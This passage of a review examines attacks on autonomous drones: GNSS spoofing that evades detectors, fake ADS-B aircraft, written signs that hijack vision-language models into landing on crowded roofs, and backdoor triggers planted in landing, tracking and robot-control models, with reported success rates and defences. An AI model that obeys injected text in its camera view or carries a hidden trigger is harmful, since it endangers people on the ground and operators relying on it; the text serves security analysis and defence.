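More recent research concentrates on attacks that stay below the alarm threshold, with widely varying results. Zeng and colleagues cite one that turned a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees in 670 seconds without triggering an alarm, which would put the drone about 20 metres off course after a kilometre on that heading. They also cite an experiment with a road vehicle in which the false position moved 157 metres in 100 seconds. An error of 20 metres is enough to deliver a parcel to the wrong garden or fly a survey drone into a crane,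 but an attacker who wants to land a drone at a chosen spot needs a much larger error.

None of this difficulty applies to someone who only wants to stop deliveries. The Lithuanian jamming brought down drones without anyone steering them.

### Groups of drones and receivers

A simple spoofer transmits one set of signals, which gives every receiver in range the same position, even if the receivers are ten metres apart. A drone with two well-separated receivers, or a group of drones that share their positions, could therefore detect spoofing by checking whether the receivers give the same position.

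*GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) shows that several coordinated transmitters can defeat this check. The system shifts the positions of all receivers in an area while almost preserving the distances between them. In tests with commercial receivers about 10 metres apart, the distance between their false positions was wrong by 0.97 metres on average, an error that ordinary GNSS noise can hide. Each false position also follows the receiver's real movements, so it doesn't conflict with the IMU. The researchers didn't attack a flying drone, and the system would be much harder to set up than a single transmitter. They also found that widely spaced receivers could detect the attack by collecting errors over time, although this would delay the alarm.

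*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls the same kind of weakness a "structural blind spot" and proposes anchoring the group to an absolute reference. Comparing one drone's position with a landmark can reveal a shift that comparisons within the formation miss because all the drones move together.

Small position errors matter more when drones fly in a group. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that many defences ignore false offsets of up to about 10 metres because they resemble normal GPS error. A single drone in open air can usually tolerate such an offset, but in a formation, where each drone adjusts its course to its neighbours, an error in one drone's position can cause others to collide. Several of Wing's or Zipline's aircraft may share the air above one depot, though they don't fly in formation.

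Another defence checks which directions the signals arrive from. Satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. An array of antennas can detect this difference, but large arrays are too heavy and expensive for most small drones. Zeng and colleagues cite a version with three low-cost antennas, which may be light enough for larger delivery aircraft.

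### Cameras as a substitute for satellites

A drone can navigate by camera in two ways. Visual odometry measures how the scene shifts from frame to frame and adds up the movements. Its errors also add up, so it is most useful over short periods. Map matching compares the view below with stored aerial or satellite images and gives an absolute position, which is what the worked example needed. Learned models increasingly do the matching because they can cope with changes in season, light and viewing angle, but they also expose navigation to the weaknesses of learned perception. Matching is difficult over featureless water, fresh snow and building sites that have changed since the last survey.

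Zeng and colleagues conclude that cameras and inertial sensors can support navigation briefly, but that only GNSS provides precise absolute positions over long periods. This may be too pessimistic for a parcel drone flying for several minutes over a well-mapped suburb.

To defeat such a cross-check, an attacker has to falsify both sources consistently. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) studied a simulated drone that used a printed marker to follow a ground vehicle or land on it. If an attacker changes only the camera images, the drone moves in a way that its GPS and IMU readings contradict, and an anomaly detector will probably notice. The researchers therefore changed the images and the sensor readings together. They made the false deviation grow smoothly, as the physics of flight would allow, and moved the marker in the image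 to match.

Their definition of stealth covers every possible detector. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector can satisfy

probability of detecting the attack > probability of a false alarm + ε

With ε at 0.02, a detector that raises false alarms 1% of the time would catch the attack at most 3% of the time. In the simulations, the attacks evaded both a chi-square test and a deep-learning detector. The attacks did not rely on a flaw in a neural network, so a better-trained vision model would not have stopped them.

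Khazraei and colleagues make the demanding assumption that the attacker can read and replace data inside the drone's network. Without that access, someone on the ground would have to produce matching radio signals, visual scenes and perhaps motion-sensor errors while the drone moved. Flight tests of such an attack are hard to find. For now, the work is better evidence of the limits of cross-checks in principle than of a practical threat to deliveries.

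Falsifying the position alone may be enough if a learned planner uses it without cross-checking it. Zeng and colleagues cite an attack that made a drone fly into obstacles by altering the relative position and heading supplied to its planner, which was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The drone's map of the obstacles could have been correct, since the error was in its position relative to them.

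### Learned detectors and the data behind them

A learned spoofing detector classifies a signal as genuine or false using numbers the receiver already produces, such as signal strength, frequency shift and clock error. Some detectors also compare these numbers with the drone's motion. The published scores look excellent. Most of the figures below come from the survey by Zeng and colleagues.

| Method | Test | Result | False alarms |
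|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, a network that learns what normal signals look like | Data set of signal features | 99.53% accuracy | 1% |
| XGBoost, a combination of decision trees | Data set of signal features | 95.25% accuracy | 4.3% |
| Logistic regression comparing GNSS with motion sensors | Data from real flights | 96.77% of alarms correct | 1.59% |
| Conventional test of signal strength and frequency shift | Drone experiments | Over 95% accuracy | 5% |
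| Silva's system, with a chi-square test | 20 live flights, false drift added in software | 92% of attacks detected | 4.1% |

The rows cover different attacks and measures, so they can't be ranked. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem. If a detector with a 1% rate checks the signal once a second during a ten-minute flight, it will produce about six false alarms. The operator can require several alarms in a row before the drone reacts, but a real attack then has more time to take effect.

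Silva's test is the most informative about flight because a real quadcopter flew with the detector running. But Silva added the drift to the navigation data in software, so the receiver never processed a false radio signal. The average detection time was 180 milliseconds, which is surprisingly short for a gradual drift. In the worked example, the false position moves 9 centimetres in that time. Silva's drift must have been much faster, or the test must have measured the delay from some point after the drift began. Either way, the 92% is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an attacker who shifts the position slowly.

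Silva's system also sends the drone home if the anomaly lasts more than two seconds. This makes sense only if the drone has another source of position by then, since a return flight guided by the false signal would end in the wrong place. Most countermeasures only raise an alarm. In *SemperFi*, Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues designed a receiver that also looks for the real satellite signals underneath the false ones and recovers the true position.

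A bigger weakness of learned detectors is that they can fail when the data change. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reports that an earlier detector, built to generalise, reached only 44% accuracy on one recording from TEXBAT, a public collection of spoofed signals. If half the samples were genuine, that is worse than random guessing. Zeng and colleagues cite a detector of similar design that scored about 99% on the simple and intermediate recordings in the same collection, which suggests that a high average on easy attacks can hide failure on a subtle one.

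Some researchers now design their tests around this problem. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats its largest set of road data only as a test under familiar conditions, and uses a separate set to check whether the detector works in another location. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) instead generates many kinds of artificial attacks for training. This eases the shortage of examples, but the detector still learns only from attacks its designers thought of.

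Adaptive attackers are harder to detect because they choose which data the detector receives. The slow drifts described above exploit this by keeping each reading within the range that the detector has learned to treat as normal. An attacker could also interfere earlier, while the detector is being trained. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) considers drones that jointly train a detector, where two of the ten participants plant a hidden exception in it. The experiment simulated all ten drones from one receiver's data, so it is weak evidence about a real fleet.

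A learned detector is therefore a useful addition to a physical cross-check, but a poor replacement for one. An attacker may be able to imitate the statistics of a genuine signal, but would find it much harder to defeat a check that compares the buildings seen by the drone's camera with its map.

### Aircraft that don't exist

Crewed aircraft broadcast their identity, position and velocity over ADS-B, and some drones carry receivers so they can avoid these aircraft. The messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main attacks as inventing "ghost" aircraft, changing an aircraft's apparent identity, and sending so many messages that real ones get lost.

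Small drones generally don't transmit ADS-B. In their survey, Sharifi and colleagues explain that regulators discourage or prohibit it because thousands of drones would overload the channel. US drones instead broadcast their identity, position, velocity and altitude through Remote ID, which the survey describes as highly unsecured. Under plans for drone traffic management, service companies would collect this information and share it between operators, so a false Remote ID message could affect drones that never received it directly.

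A collision-avoidance system uses a reported position and velocity to predict how close two aircraft will come. If r is the other aircraft's position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, both as vectors, the closest approach comes after

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and the distance at that moment is |r + v × t|. A ghost 1,200 metres ahead, apparently closing at 60 metres a second on a direct course, gives a time of 20 seconds and a distance of zero. The system has to respond, for instance by descending, turning or stopping. The calculation is correct, and only the aircraft is missing.

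One ghost aircraft would probably cause a detour or a delay. Several could block a delivery route or keep a drone hovering until its battery ran low. Ghazanfari and colleagues also warn that an autopilot could receive conflicting avoidance commands and alternate between them. Their survey mainly concerns air taxis and systems inherited from airliners. Published flight tests of ghost aircraft against delivery drones are hard to find, so it is unknown how Wing's or Zipline's drones would respond.

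The opposite error is more dangerous. If false GNSS signals give the drone a false position, it miscalculates its distance from every real aircraft that reports its position correctly. This also affects learned avoidance systems. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains an avoidance system to withstand computed changes to its inputs, then tests it with a constant false offset in position. The offset differs from the computed changes in size and statistical pattern, so the training doesn't guarantee protection against it.

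### What authentication would change

Authentication adds a cryptographic signature that only the real sender can produce. Europe's Galileo system offers this for its civilian navigation messages, and Zeng and colleagues say it greatly reduces the risk of tampering. But the signature covers only the content of the signals, and a receiver calculates its position from when they arrive. Tibaldo and colleagues cite researchers who got around Galileo's protection by selectively delaying genuine signals. Authentication would make spoofing harder by preventing attackers from inventing a satellite's messages, but a drone would still need to check its position against other sensors.

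Signed traffic broadcasts would make it much harder to fake an aircraft, provided that receivers also rejected replayed recordings of old messages. They would not help when the sender has the wrong position. A drone that calculated its position from false signals would still sign its broadcast correctly, and other aircraft would accept it.

Adding signatures to ADS-B is also difficult. A message has room for 56 bits of content, and a common type of digital signature needs 512. Older aircraft would keep sending unsigned messages for years, and a drone could not safely ignore them, because ignoring a real helicopter is much worse than dodging a ghost. During that time, an attacker could still send unsigned messages about ghost aircraft.

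Ground stations can check the position reported in a broadcast without changing the broadcast's format. A message sent from halfway between two receivers should reach both at the same moment. If the message reports that position but comes from a rooftop 1.5 kilometres closer to one receiver, it arrives there 5 microseconds earlier. With enough receivers, ground stations can use these differences to locate the transmitter, a method called multilateration. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend it alongside comparisons with onboard sensors and checks that an aircraft's reported movements are physically possible. Buildings block signals at the heights where delivery drones fly, so a city would need many receivers, and operators would probably install them first around busy depots.

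## Written signs that redirect drones guided by language models

Text in a camera's view, like an ADS-B message, carries no proof of its source. This matters for drones that use a vision-language model, because the model reads words in an image as well as recognising objects. In visual prompt injection, someone places text in the camera's view so that the model treats it as an instruction or as reliable information about the scene. Unlike the umbrella patterns, these signs are in plain language that a passer-by could read.

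The evidence comes from still pictures, simulators and ground robots. None of the studies described here used a sign to redirect a real drone in flight.

### Three jobs for a language model

In the most limited role, conventional software flies the drone and uses the model for only one decision, such as choosing the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. The model receives a camera image and a written question, and software turns its answer into a destination.

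A model can also help a drone find a target from a written description, such as a red car of a particular make. In CloudTrack, a research system, a detector marks every car in view, a vision-language model checks which one fits the description, and the drone follows that car. The obvious uses are in policing and security. If the model picks the wrong car, the drone can follow it even when the tracker works perfectly.

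The most ambitious designs let the model output flight actions directly. *AerialVLA* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes forward and downward camera views, a description of the target and a rough direction. It outputs either a command to land or three numbers that set how far to fly forward, climb or descend, and turn. An ordinary flight controller keeps the aircraft stable. The model in *AutoFly* (Sun, Si and colleagues, 2026) is similar but outputs speeds. It also estimates depth from a single camera, so it may share the weaknesses of learned depth estimation.

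Models that fly the drone directly are a long way from commercial use. AerialVLA flew only in a simulator, where a flight counted as a success if it ended within 20 metres of the target. A parcel drone that far off could easily be in the wrong garden. The model succeeded in 48% of flights on familiar maps, compared with 94.5% for human pilots, and in 37.6% on new maps. Each decision took 0.38 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. The drone covers less than 40 centimetres in that time at the simulated speed of 1 metre a second, but would cover almost 6 metres at 15 metres a second. AutoFly is somewhat closer to practical use. About 1,000 of its 13,476 training flights were real, and Sun and colleagues report consistent performance in simulated and real environments.

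A drone that takes advice from a language model is much easier to build. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHAI* that several commercial flight controllers already let off-the-shelf models direct a drone. Written signs probably can't redirect parcel drones yet, but a small firm that adds a chatbot's model to a survey or security drone could face this risk sooner.

### How a sign becomes an instruction

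A vision-language model has three main parts. A vision encoder, V, turns the picture into lists of numbers. A second component, T, turns the typed instruction into lists of the same kind. A language model, L, processes them together and writes the answer:

answer = L(V(image), T(instruction))

Training teaches the language model to connect written words in a picture with their meaning, since people want it to read labels, forms and road signs. By the time the model processes a sign, the sign's meaning is mixed in with the operator's request. The model can often tell which words came from the picture, but nothing in the design makes it give the operator's words priority. A developer can add an instruction to ignore signs, but the model treats that instruction as more text to consider, and the software doesn't enforce it.

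A sign should carry over between models more easily than the umbrella patterns did, because it exploits the ability to read, which any useful vision-language model has. Burbano and colleagues also tried computed patterns on a landing task, using LLaVA, an open model whose internals they could access. A pattern covering 5.5% of the picture made the model choose the wrong roof in 10% of cases. One covering 64% raised that to only 40% and would be too large to put up in practice.

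### Choosing the wrong roof

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University developed CHAI, which stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". In the landing task, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. The attack succeeds if the model chooses the crowded roof. In the search task, the attacker puts a sign on a civilian car to make CloudTrack identify the car as a police car. The third task uses a self-driving system called DriveLM, and a sign might make a car move off while pedestrians are crossing.

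In this black-box attack, the attacker can send pictures to the same model and read its answers, which is realistic for a model that anyone can use online. The attacker also knows the drone's task and its system prompt, the standing instructions the developer wrote for the model. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. The attack would be harder against a company that keeps its prompt secret and uses a private model.

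The attacker can't predict exactly where the drone will be when it takes its picture, so the sign has to work from many viewpoints. The researchers therefore scored each candidate sign s on a whole set of sample images:

score(s) = number of images for which s produces the attacker's chosen answer

A language model suggested wordings, and a search program then looked for the combination of wording and colours with the highest score. The team tested the resulting signs on images from the search and on new ones, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model with 8 billion parameters.

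| Task | Model | Images used to design the sign | New images | New images without a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Aerial search | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Aerial search | InternVL2.5 | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

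The last column shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer without the sign. GPT-4o almost never did, so nearly all of its errors were due to the sign. InternVL2.5 made many of the same mistakes without it, and in the driving task the sign raised its error rate by only about 18 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for aerial search, but the highest figure in its results is 92.5%, and its conclusion gives 93%.

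The data set was small, with just over a hundred images mentioned across all the tasks. The drone images came from a simulator, and the researchers added the signs digitally. The driving images showed real streets. The landing images used for the search showed only two buildings in one city, but GPT-4o's result hardly changed on new images from varied cities.

The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. With poorly chosen words and optimised colours, the sign worked on GPT-4o in 6.3% of landing images. Better words in plain colours raised this to 25.5%, and the full method raised it to 72.8%. In the search task, better words in plain colours reached 86.5%. Some signs failed completely.

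A sign designed for a single picture did better on that picture, with an 84.4% success rate for landing, but its success rate fell to 48.4% on new pictures. Simulated rain barely changed GPT-4o's landing result. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in driving examples, so people nearby may not understand a sign that works on the model.

### From single pictures to a moving vehicle

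Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a closed loop in AirSim, the simulator used for AerialVLA. One roof was clear and the other was covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed among the debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

This rate is higher than for the still images, but it comes from one pair of roofs and repeated flights along the same path. The sign kept working as the drone's height and angle and the lighting changed, but it might not work as often elsewhere. As the drone approaches the roof, the sign becomes easier to read, but the obstacles also become easier to see, and a separate check of the landing area might still reject the roof.

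According to the model's explanation, the clear roof looked empty, but the model selected the other because only that one had an explicit indication that it was safe. The operator had asked which roof was safe and the sign seemed to answer the question, so the sign didn't have to override an order.

The physical test used a small robotic car, not a drone. The researchers placed another robot in its path, so the correct decision was to stop. They put printed signs on that robot or beside the route, then photographed the scene with the car's camera in different positions and lighting and checked what each model would do.

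| Model | No sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The figure of at least 87% applies to GPT-4o on photographs from a ground vehicle. In one case, its answer warned that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign. The model had detected the danger, so better obstacle recognition alone would not have prevented the error.

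Distance and viewing angle would make a sign harder for a drone to read, and so would low image resolution. AerialVLA squeezes its two camera views into one image of 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 112 rows for each view. By the pinhole formula, letters a metre tall and 20 metres away would fill only about 3 rows, too few to read. Low resolution would therefore protect AerialVLA from most distant signs, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this. Later models may not have this protection, because developers have good reasons to give them sharper images.

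### Some signs have to be obeyed

A drone has to obey some strangers' signs and ignore others. A survey drone should keep out of an area that a site manager has marked as closed, and an emergency landing system should heed a high-voltage warning. Stopping the model from reading signs would be the simplest defence, but the drone would then miss signs like these.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem trust-boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates commands from outside data. A drone should sometimes obey a warning sign even though the sign is outside data, but a fake sign can look identical to a real one.

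They tested seven models on editing pictures and handling household objects. In each case the user gave an instruction, and text in the image either gave a useful warning or was meant to redirect the model. The main evaluation used 250 editing cases and 100 object-handling cases. They counted an attack as successful if the model's plan was closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's.

Most of the models could read the text but often left it out of their plans. With plain text in the corner of a picture, GPT-4o followed misleading instructions in 7.8% of editing cases and helpful ones in 55.9%. Rewording the text with methods from attacks on chatbots raised the rate for misleading instructions to 28.7%. An even longer version lowered it to 4.7%, apparently because the extra words obscured the instruction.

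These rates are far below CHAI's for the same model. One reason is that CHAI searched for the most effective wording and colours. Another is probably the difference in what the user asked the model to do. In Chang's tests, a misleading sign had to compete with a clear instruction from the user. In CHAI's landing task, the user asked for a judgement, and the sign supplied false evidence for it. If this second explanation is right, an instruction such as "land on the north roof" would be much harder to hijack than a request to find a safe roof. But a landing adviser's purpose is to find a safe place to land, so developers can't avoid the problem by rewording the request.

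Ignoring signs can be as harmful as following them. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, GPT-4o planned to move an object despite a handwritten warning about wet paint. In another, it refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork.

### Reading first, then judging

Chang and colleagues propose splitting the work between three calls to the same model. The first call only lists the text and symbols in the image. The second compares this list with the user's instruction and the safety rules for the task, and classifies the text as helpful or misleading. The third makes a plan that follows the text if it is helpful and the user's instruction otherwise.

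Across the seven models, this cut the success rate of misleading text to an average of 2.5%. Most models followed more than 95% of the helpful text. By comparison, a filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every attack but also every useful warning. DeepSeek-VL, one of the smaller models, benefited least and followed only 38% of helpful text in one set of tests.

The listing and judging steps are both necessary. When the researchers added only the listing step to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model followed misleading text 36% of the time, up from 5.5%, presumably because listing made it focus on the text without assessing it. With only the judging step, the model ignored almost all helpful text.

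The three-step method does much worse against computed noise, which contains no readable words. With full access to a Qwen model, the researchers made noise that redirected it in 94% of cases, and the method reduced this rate only to 56%. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the rate to under 4%. The noise barely transferred to other models, and an attacker has to alter the digital image to add it, so it is less of a concern for a drone's camera than a sign is.

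The evidence that the defence works for drones is limited to one case study, in which Chang and colleagues recreated CHAI's rooftop attack on Qwen. The model chose the crowded roof without the defence and the safe roof with it. The defence's three calls to the model also take longer than one, which may be acceptable for a hovering drone but not for one that is losing power. A model that runs on a company's servers, as GPT-4o does, needs a working data link, which may have failed when a drone has to make an emergency landing.

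A drone needs to apply the rule for helpful text more cautiously, because once the judging step accepts a sign, the plan follows the sign instead of the user. One wrong verdict can therefore let a false sign determine the whole decision. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that official-sounding wording could mislead the judge. A plausible false notice that a roof is closed is especially hard to detect, because comparing the words with a picture can't always show whether the roof is closed.

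Drones may be safer if signs can forbid an action but never authorise one. The drone would ignore a sign claiming that a roof is safe, but a warning could still stop it from using the roof. False warnings could push the drone towards a worse site, so it would still need another way to check for people and obstacles.

Burbano and colleagues consider requiring proof of who gave an instruction, but note that this works only when the trusted people are known in advance. A fenced building site comes closer to meeting that condition than a public street does. Burbano and colleagues also suggest filtering text, training models to resist visual instructions and adapting mathematical guarantees developed for printed patterns, but they tested none of these defences.

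### Haze in the camera image

Image noise can also mislead a navigation model. Li and Jiang (2026), in *AdvNav*, added smooth, haze-like noise to the images that a simulated agent received as it followed written directions through buildings. The agent was not a drone, and it moved by choosing the next fixed viewpoint at each step.

This attack is also black-box. The attacker can run the same route repeatedly, see how likely the agent was to choose each action, and adjust the noise. An attack succeeds if the agent completes a route with clear images and fails with the noise. The attack succeeded on 49.7% of routes with HAMT, a specialised navigation model. With MapGPT, which uses a general language model to navigate, it succeeded on 66.0% of routes using Qwen3-VL and 87.3% using GPT-4V.

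These agents were fragile even without the new method, since conventional grainy noise, also tuned against the agent, caused failures on 76.9% of GPT-4V's routes. If a model's decisions vary between runs, repeated attempts will also produce some failures by chance, which could inflate the scores.

The larger problem for an attacker is that the noise changes every image after the camera has taken it, so someone without access to the drone could not apply it in this form. The results are more useful for judging how such agents might cope with fog or a dusty lens. A short indoor route with fixed stopping points is also a poor substitute for flight, where a drone has to deal with wind and can't pause safely at every decision.

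### Resistance in newer models

The tests of signs provide only limited evidence about newer models. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the newest of the seven models that Chang and colleagues tested. In one set of tests without their defence, it followed none of the misleading text, compared with 8% for GPT-4o, because it ignored nearly all signs. It followed only 3.7% of the helpful text, compared with 65% for GPT-4o.

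With the three-step defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text. So it could read and judge signs when the software prompted it to, but rarely did so on its own. These results don't show how it would respond to a sign optimised with CHAI's method, and they may not hold for later models.

AdvNav succeeded less often against Qwen3-VL than against the older GPT-4V, but this doesn't establish that newer models resist the attack better. The two models come from different developers, and Qwen3-VL also navigated better with clear images, so its greater general ability could explain the difference.

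α³-SecBench, the benchmark of scripted drone missions by Ferrag and colleagues, covers more recent models but tests something different. The models receive mission data as text, with no camera images, so a good score says nothing about whether they would obey a sign. What the benchmark can show is whether a model acts safely once it suspects an attack. It gives a model three turns to raise an alarm and five to take a safe action, such as landing, hovering or returning home.

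| Model | Detected the attack | Took a safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 99.0% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 17.5% |

Each row covers between 80 and 100 missions. Newer or larger models were not consistently safer. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than its predecessor on both measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected every attack but took a safe action in fewer than one mission in five.

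Even the detection rates are probably higher than they would be in real flight. During an attack, the benchmark supplies a list of symptoms and a hint about which part of the system is affected. A drone that encountered a real sign on a roof would not get that hint.

The total score combines three parts:

total = 0.35 × security + 0.35 × resilience + 0.30 × trust

The security score covers how quickly a model detects an attack and how well it identifies the weakness being exploited. Resilience covers how quickly it takes a safe action. Trust starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 each time the model issues an unsafe command or tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. GPT-5 mini tried to use non-existent tools 686 times in 97 missions. Conventional software in a drone should reject unsafe or invalid commands before they reach the motors.

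The benchmark's list of safe actions is also too simple, since a model gets credit for returning home even when the attack has falsified the drone's position.

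## Triggers hidden in a model before it flies

A backdoor attack exploits a reaction that someone has planted in a model, rather than the model's ability to read, as a written sign does. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. The evidence on backdoors comes from still images, simulators, robot arms and small ground robots. None of the experiments described here made a drone go wrong in flight.

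### Planting the trigger and showing it

Suppose a model is trained to sort pictures of landing pads into "clear" and "blocked". An attacker adds pictures of clear pads that carry a small mark to the training data, and labels them all "blocked". Only the mark separates these pictures from those of other clear pads, so the model learns to treat marked pads as an exception while it learns the real task. An attacker who has the finished weights can add the same exception by training the model a little further.

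Months later, someone puts the mark on a real pad. The model classifies the pad as blocked, and the drone flies on. By then the attacker needs no access to the drone or its software, and can remove the mark afterwards.

Two numbers describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. Triggered success is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The numbers in this table are invented:

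| Test | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ordinary pictures: correct answers | 1,924 (96.2%) | 1,920 (96.0%) |
| 200 marked pictures of clear pads: answer "blocked" | 6 (3%) | 190 (95%) |

A developer normally runs only the first test, and a gap of 0.2 percentage points could easily be chance. A few marked pictures in the ordinary test set would hardly help. If a share q of the pictures carries the mark, then:

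measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy on marked pictures

With one marked picture in a thousand, the backdoored model's score falls from 96.0% to 95.9%.

Inspecting images won't reveal every kind of trigger either. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes triggers that work in a single moment from those made up of a sequence of steps, and *StepTrigger* (2026) uses the state of a legged robot's contact with the ground as its trigger.

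### The landing-pad study

*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to delivery and security drones. The researchers filmed landing pads from a custom-built aircraft and took more than 5,000 images from the videos. They added a trigger, a small geometric pattern, to 30% of the training images and gave those images wrong labels. The trained model was right on 96.4% of clean test data and 73.3% of data with the trigger.

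This is good evidence that an image classifier for landing pads can learn a backdoor, which few researchers would have doubted, but weak evidence that the attack would work on a drone in flight. The model classified still images, and no drone flew with it. A drone coming in to land takes dozens of pictures from changing heights and angles, and the pattern might trigger the backdoor in only some of them. The abstract also describes a test of DroNet, a network designed for drone navigation, but the experiment used a model based on VGG16, a general image classifier.

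Roughly 900 of the about 3,000 training images carried the pattern, which is an unusually large share. An attacker adding images to another team's dataset would be unlikely to get that many in unnoticed. The share matters much less if the attacker supplies the whole model, because the buyer may never see the training data.

The paper doesn't report an attack success rate, and the fall of 23 percentage points can't be read as one because it depends on how many of the test pictures carried the pattern. By the formula above, if every picture in the triggered test carried it, the model was wrong on about 27% of them, and some of those errors would have happened anyway. If only 30% carried it, as in the training set, the model must have been wrong on about 81% of the marked pictures. The attack could therefore be anything from unreliable to fairly strong.

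In Ahmari and colleagues' example, the model classifies a safe landing zone as unsafe. A drone would probably divert or hover, which is most serious for a security drone returning to its dock with a low battery. The opposite error, classifying a blocked pad as clear, would be more dangerous.

### Trackers and detectors

Older experiments are relevant to drones that follow people. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor that makes an object tracker lose its target even if the trigger appears in only one or a few frames, whereas the umbrella patterns had to hold the tracker's box for the whole approach. A brief trigger would suit someone trying to escape a security drone, but it wouldn't bring the drone within reach.

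In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), Luo, Li and colleagues made a detector miss any object that carried their pattern. Both teams report success in digital and physical tests, but they tested the models, not flying drones. Viewing angle is a particular problem from the air, where the same object can appear at almost any size and orientation. *DETOUR* (2026) addresses this by training a detector to react to a trigger, such as a mug, at different sizes and from several viewpoints.

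### When the attacker controls only the camera view

Many robots combine a camera with other sensors, and someone on the ground can change what the camera records without changing the other sensors' readings. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested how this affects a backdoor. They targeted a policy (a model that chooses each movement) trained by reinforcement learning. It steered a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using a camera and a lidar.

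The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The attack succeeded if the robot then made the movement the researchers had chosen, such as turning, stopping or driving straight at an obstacle. They compared their method with three earlier ones on the real robot:

| Policy | Reached its goal without the patch | Made the chosen movement with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
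| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| The new method | 89.1% | 83.5% |

The earlier methods had worked well in simulators where the attacker controlled all of the policy's inputs. On the real robot, the lidar readings accompanying the patch varied each time, and the policy often failed to react to it. Huang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a range of similar patches. When they used a single fixed patch instead, their method's success rate dropped to 43.4%.

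In one demonstration, a robot drove into an obstacle even though its lidar readings were genuine throughout. A second sensor doesn't help if the same backdoored model interprets both. Separate software that the attacker hasn't altered has to compare the sensors' readings.

Poisoning more of the training data makes the attack easier to notice. When the researchers raised the poisoned share of training steps from 5% to 15%, the attack success rate rose only to 89.4%, while the robot's ordinary success rate fell to 81.6%. A buyer who knew how well a clean policy performs might notice a drop of that size.

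The paper describes an attacker who can only alter a small share of the training data, but its method also adds a training step that pushes the policy towards the chosen movement, so an attacker using it would need control over the training itself. The robot moved indoors at no more than 0.22 metres a second, so its camera took a picture about every centimetre. A drone flying at 5 metres a second with the same camera would take one roughly every 20 centimetres and have far fewer chances to detect the patch.

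### Models that turn pictures and instructions into movement

Models that output movements directly, like AerialVLA, are called vision-language-action models. Most research on backdoors in them uses robot arms.

*BadVLA* (2025) reports average success rates of 96% to 98% on simulated arms for three triggers, two of them everyday objects. With the trigger in view, the arm completed between 0% and 5% of its tasks. Without it, the arm completed at least 93%. The paper's success rate combines both effects:

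success = (1 − T / T₀) × (C / C₀), up to a maximum of 100%

T and C are the backdoored model's task success with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are the same for a clean model. A high score means that the arm fails when the trigger appears and works well otherwise, but not that the attacker chooses its movements. The failing arm starts normally and then drifts off course, and a drone with a similar fault might be just as unpredictable.

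In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make a robot arm open its gripper within a twentieth of a second of the trigger appearing. In simulation, this worked in 98.67% of trials with only 0.31% of the dataset's 432 demonstrations altered, which is one or two demonstrations. On a real arm, with 4% of the demonstrations altered, the attack worked in 20% of 200 trials.

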